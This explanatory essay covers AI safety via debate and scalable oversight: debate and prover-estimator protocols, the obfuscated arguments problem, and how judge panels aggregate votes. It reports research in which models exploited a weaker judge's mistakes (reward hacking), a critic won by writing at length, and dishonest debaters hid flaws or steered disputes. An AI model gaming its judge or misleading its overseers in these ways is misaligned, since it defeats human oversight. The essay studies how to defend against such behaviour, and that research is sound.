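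2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and developers train both debaters to win.

The judge doesn't have to work through the whole question. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million. It must also state how many are in the lower half of that range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half is also false, and the opponent says which. The debaters then split that half the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

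Oversight by debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as a question for experiments. In their first test, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing debaters chose the pixels.

Agents in multi-agent debate usually work toward a good joint answer and can concede to one another, whereas in oversight by debate, a debater that concedes loses. Researchers also often assign the sides, so a debater's statements aren't evidence of what it would answer alone. The judge's conclusion is therefore the one to examine.

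*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses methods from mediation to help the AI systems resolve their disagreement together, and reports better results than standard debate. But cooperation brings back the risk that the systems will agree without having found the truth.

### Experiments with judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters argued about a story that only they could read. Debate helped weaker judges answer questions about the story, and human judges did better than AI ones. Zachary Kenton and others (2024) found that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate offered little benefit over having the judge answer directly.

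*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test without hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, such as whether supersonic airliners ever operated commercially. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic, but the researchers gave the AI judges in this table no such belief.

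| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly improved human judgments, but the final accuracy is less impressive. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up right, and a group that size could do as well by guessing at random. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance, but the drop for Gemma is too large for that. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the larger models probably knew many of these facts already.

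Debate may be more useful for training than for settling single questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve math problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its solutions and supplying the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution prevented most of this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward.

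The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that human judges can be swayed too. Manipulative styles of argument moved their verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

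Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. One of their examples is RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on finding the factors, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Splitting the range further leads to the same problem.

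The same thing happened when people debated physics problems in ordinary language. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from plausible claims, only a few of which were false, and the honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere. To the judge, such an argument looks much like an honest but complicated one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a way round this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version, in which the debaters have different jobs:

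1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator states how probable it thinks a yes is.
2. The prover splits the question into sub-questions whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers.
4. The prover picks a sub-question and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The debaters split that sub-question in turn, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

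In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. The error is measured against the estimator's new probabilities in every round except the last, which uses the human answer instead. The stakes grow each round, so the human answer counts most.

Suppose a prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true, while also stating that they are not all true. The prover picks a part and says that 90% is too low. If a person then checks that part, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average, even though the estimator hasn't found the false part.

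But an estimator could also cast doubt on a sound argument by giving every part a slightly low probability, so the method protects honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

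The worst case is a checklist on which every item must hold, where ρ equals the number of items. With ten items, each up to 5% likely to be wrong, the conclusion can be up to 50% likely to be wrong, so ρ is 10. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting and the final round is worth at most 1. For three-item checklists nested eight levels deep, the guaranteed reward is 1/19,683, which is very little for a developer to train on.

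Stability affects only whether good arguments succeed. Even when an argument is unstable, an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from gaining on average, and the theorem bounds the computation this requires. The bound grows roughly eightfold with each extra sub-question per level, so the guarantee is practical only when questions are split into a few parts. The 2025 version of the theorem defined stability differently, which led to an error that three additional authors found and fixed.

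### When honesty is not enough, and ways to avoid debate

A debate can do harm even when its verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater often has several honest ways to win and can choose among them to influence what the judge believes about some other matter. They propose checking a debater's statements for persistent bias across rounds, which limits the strategy they study but not every such influence. So even when a panel reaches a sound verdict, the other conclusions its members draw from the transcript may still be wrong.

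Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They show how a person can instead check a single untrusted system if the task is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human judgments it relies on would not change the result. To defend a false result, the system must misstate more than that fraction of the judgments, so random checks will probably expose it. If the fraction is 1%, 300 random checks find at least one misstated judgment about 95% of the time.

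*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes by returning the AI system to a saved state between questions. If the system has no outside memory, it can't adjust an answer to fit the checker's earlier questions. In a small experiment with a program as the judge, the checker consulted the judge about 76 times for tasks that involved up to 67 million judgments. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to doubt that a second debater is needed. In its model, if the honest opponent can do its job efficiently, a single system can give the same guarantees.

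People also make mistakes when they check claims. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) accounts for these mistakes in a method where a person tests one AI system's claim through a series of small checks and rejects it at the first failure. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. If a person gets each check wrong 2% of the time, a true claim survives twenty checks 67% of the time.

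### What changes when the judge is a panel

Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Aggregating answers this way may not help with a checklist. The hospital's three reviewers gave nine answers on the three conditions, six of them yes, and changing any one of those six would reverse the release.

Suppose these reviewers judge a debate between two AI systems, one arguing for the release and the other against it. The reviewers vote on whichever step the systems dispute, and the debate doesn't change their answers.

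| Disputed step | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data are anonymised | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | For release |
| The consent covers the use | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | For release |
| The recipient is authorised | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | For release |
| The data are anonymised and the consent covers the use | No | No | Yes | No | Against release |
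| The hospital should release the data | No | No | No | No | Against release |

The debater against release wins if the panel votes on the main question or on the claim that combines two conditions, but loses if it has to name any single condition that fails. The verdict depends on where the debate stops. Under the original rules, debaters continue until one of them expects no further statement to change the judge's mind, so the debater for release would ask which of the two combined conditions fails, and would win. If the debate has a fixed length, the order of speaking could decide the result.

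Prover-estimator debate resolves this uncertainty in favour of the release. In its theory, the right answer to the main question is the one that follows from human answers at the lowest level. An estimator that gives the release a low probability, because every judge opposes it, will lose to a prover that supports it. If the estimator rates all three conditions as nearly certain, it must rate the release as nearly certain too. If it gives any condition a lower probability, the prover can take that condition to the panel, which accepts it. The theorem still holds, but it supports an answer that every judge rejects.

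A defender of debate can reply that the judges' opinion on the main question deserves little weight, since debate is meant for questions that judges can't answer directly. That is convincing for a long proof that nobody can take in as a whole, but much less so for the hospital, where each judge opposes the release because of a particular condition and the main question is no harder than the conditions. Before trusting the lower-level votes, an operator would need to know why the judges object.

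Much of this argument is inference from the theory.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Majority answers to linked questions can contradict one another | Proved |
| The panel's verdict can then depend on which step is in dispute | Follows from the votes in the example |
| Majority votes on separate steps discard correct objections | Tested, but not in debates |
| Panels that judge AI debates give contradictory answers in practice | Not tested in the experiments described above |
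| Debaters learn to steer towards the level where they win | Not tested, although critics have learned to exploit a judge in other ways |

The closest experiment is in *Reasoning Jury* (2026), where panels of models looked for faulty steps in written reasoning. By majority vote, four mixed panels found between 38% and 63% of the faulty steps, and 86–93% of the steps they flagged were in fact faulty. A debater could therefore get many faulty steps past a panel, even one whose flags are usually right. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each person judged only one step of an argument. Their judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

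### Would a single trained judge solve the problem?

A single judge with consistent views can't produce the contradictions that majority votes can. Panels are also more expensive and may add little. *SLMJury* (2026) formed every possible three-judge panel from its five best small models, and the best panel was hardly more accurate than the best single judge.

A single judge can still inherit the problem from its training. Irving and colleagues expected that people wouldn't have time to judge most debates, and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts. Suppose a developer collects three people's answers to each question and trains the judge on the majority answer. In the hospital case, the labels are yes for each condition and no for the release, and a judge that learns them perfectly will repeat the contradiction. It might instead learn to give consistent answers that contradict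 some of the labels, but the developer wouldn't know in advance which ones. This too is an inference, which a developer could test by asking a trained judge the linked questions separately.

Training on each person's complete set of judgments would avoid contradictory labels. The developer could also keep the share of people who said yes instead of recording only the majority answer. In the hospital case, the shares are two thirds for each condition and zero for the release. These are consistent as probabilities, because each of the three conditions can have a two-thirds chance of holding even if all three never hold together.

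A single judge model that is run several times can act like a panel. Suppose each run finds exactly one condition unmet, but a different one each time. Every run then opposes the release, yet a majority of runs accepts each condition. Kenton and colleagues ran their judge eight times per solution, but they averaged the votes and asked only whether the final answer was correct, so this problem couldn't arise.

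### Unanimous judges

How far to trust a unanimous verdict depends on when the judges voted and what they had read. In Shu's panel of seven models, verdicts were right 65.3% of the time when the initial vote split four to three and 85.5% of the time otherwise, so a close vote was a useful warning. One exchange of views erased nearly all the panel's disagreement, so a verifier that acts afterwards has lost its best indication of which verdicts to check.

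Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake, because they all read the same debate and a falsehood that misleads one may well mislead the rest. Showing different judges separate debates on the same question might reduce this risk, though debaters built on one model could make the same misleading argument in every debate.

The answers that judges can choose from also matter. When Xu gave panels no option to say that the evidence conflicts, all three judges took a side on 71% of the claims with conflicting evidence in one dataset and 66% in another.

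Letting judges discuss a debate seems to add little. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 63.0% of the time after reading a debate and 62.2% after then discussing it with one another. Groups did best when they voted without discussion and gave confident votes more weight. With this method, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Human judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only 27.6% of judgments were that confident.

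Discussion made AI judges less accurate when the panel had to agree. In panels of three copies of one model, a consensus requirement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. But discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges differed in both model and assigned persona, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

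### Design choices for panels

Operators should collect each judge's answers privately, after the judge reads the debate but before it sees any other judge's view. These answers preserve the disagreement that a verifier needs, and the verifier should act on them before anyone asks the judges to reconsider. Comparing them with private answers collected before the debate also shows whether the judges' answers changed.

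Judges can answer the sub-questions along the disputed path, but answering every sub-question would defeat the purpose of debate. An argument with three sub-questions at each of eight levels has 6,561 questions at the lowest level. A judge who follows one path answers only 25 questions, including the main question and three sub-questions at each level.

The operator should also decide, before the debate starts, whether the panel will vote on the steps of the argument, its conclusion, or both. Otherwise a debater can win by moving the dispute to the level that favors it. The right choice depends on what the judges can assess and which mistake would do more harm. Voting on the steps makes sense when no judge can assess the whole argument. If a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal, as with patient data, the operator can require the panel to approve both the steps and the conclusion.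 That would stop the hospital's release, but it would also block some justified releases.

Fixing the level doesn't make the panel's answers consistent, so a program should compare them before anyone uses the verdict. If the answers conflict, the operator can withhold the decision, or the training reward, until someone has looked at the judges' reasons. Discarding these cases during training would be a mistake, because the debaters would then learn mostly from questions the judges already agree on.

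Finally, the verdict should come with a record of how many judges dissented, which step each rejected and why. A lone objection may be the only sign of a real fault, as the low detection rates in *Reasoning Jury* suggest. It may also be a mistake, and letting any single objection decide the verdict lowered accuracy on clear cases in Xu's panels. It is therefore better to treat an objection as a reason for a closer check than as an automatic veto. In the hospital's case, the report would show that three conditions each passed by two votes to one, with a different judge objecting each time, and that all three judges voted against the release. Whoever received it could then check the file for the patients' names.
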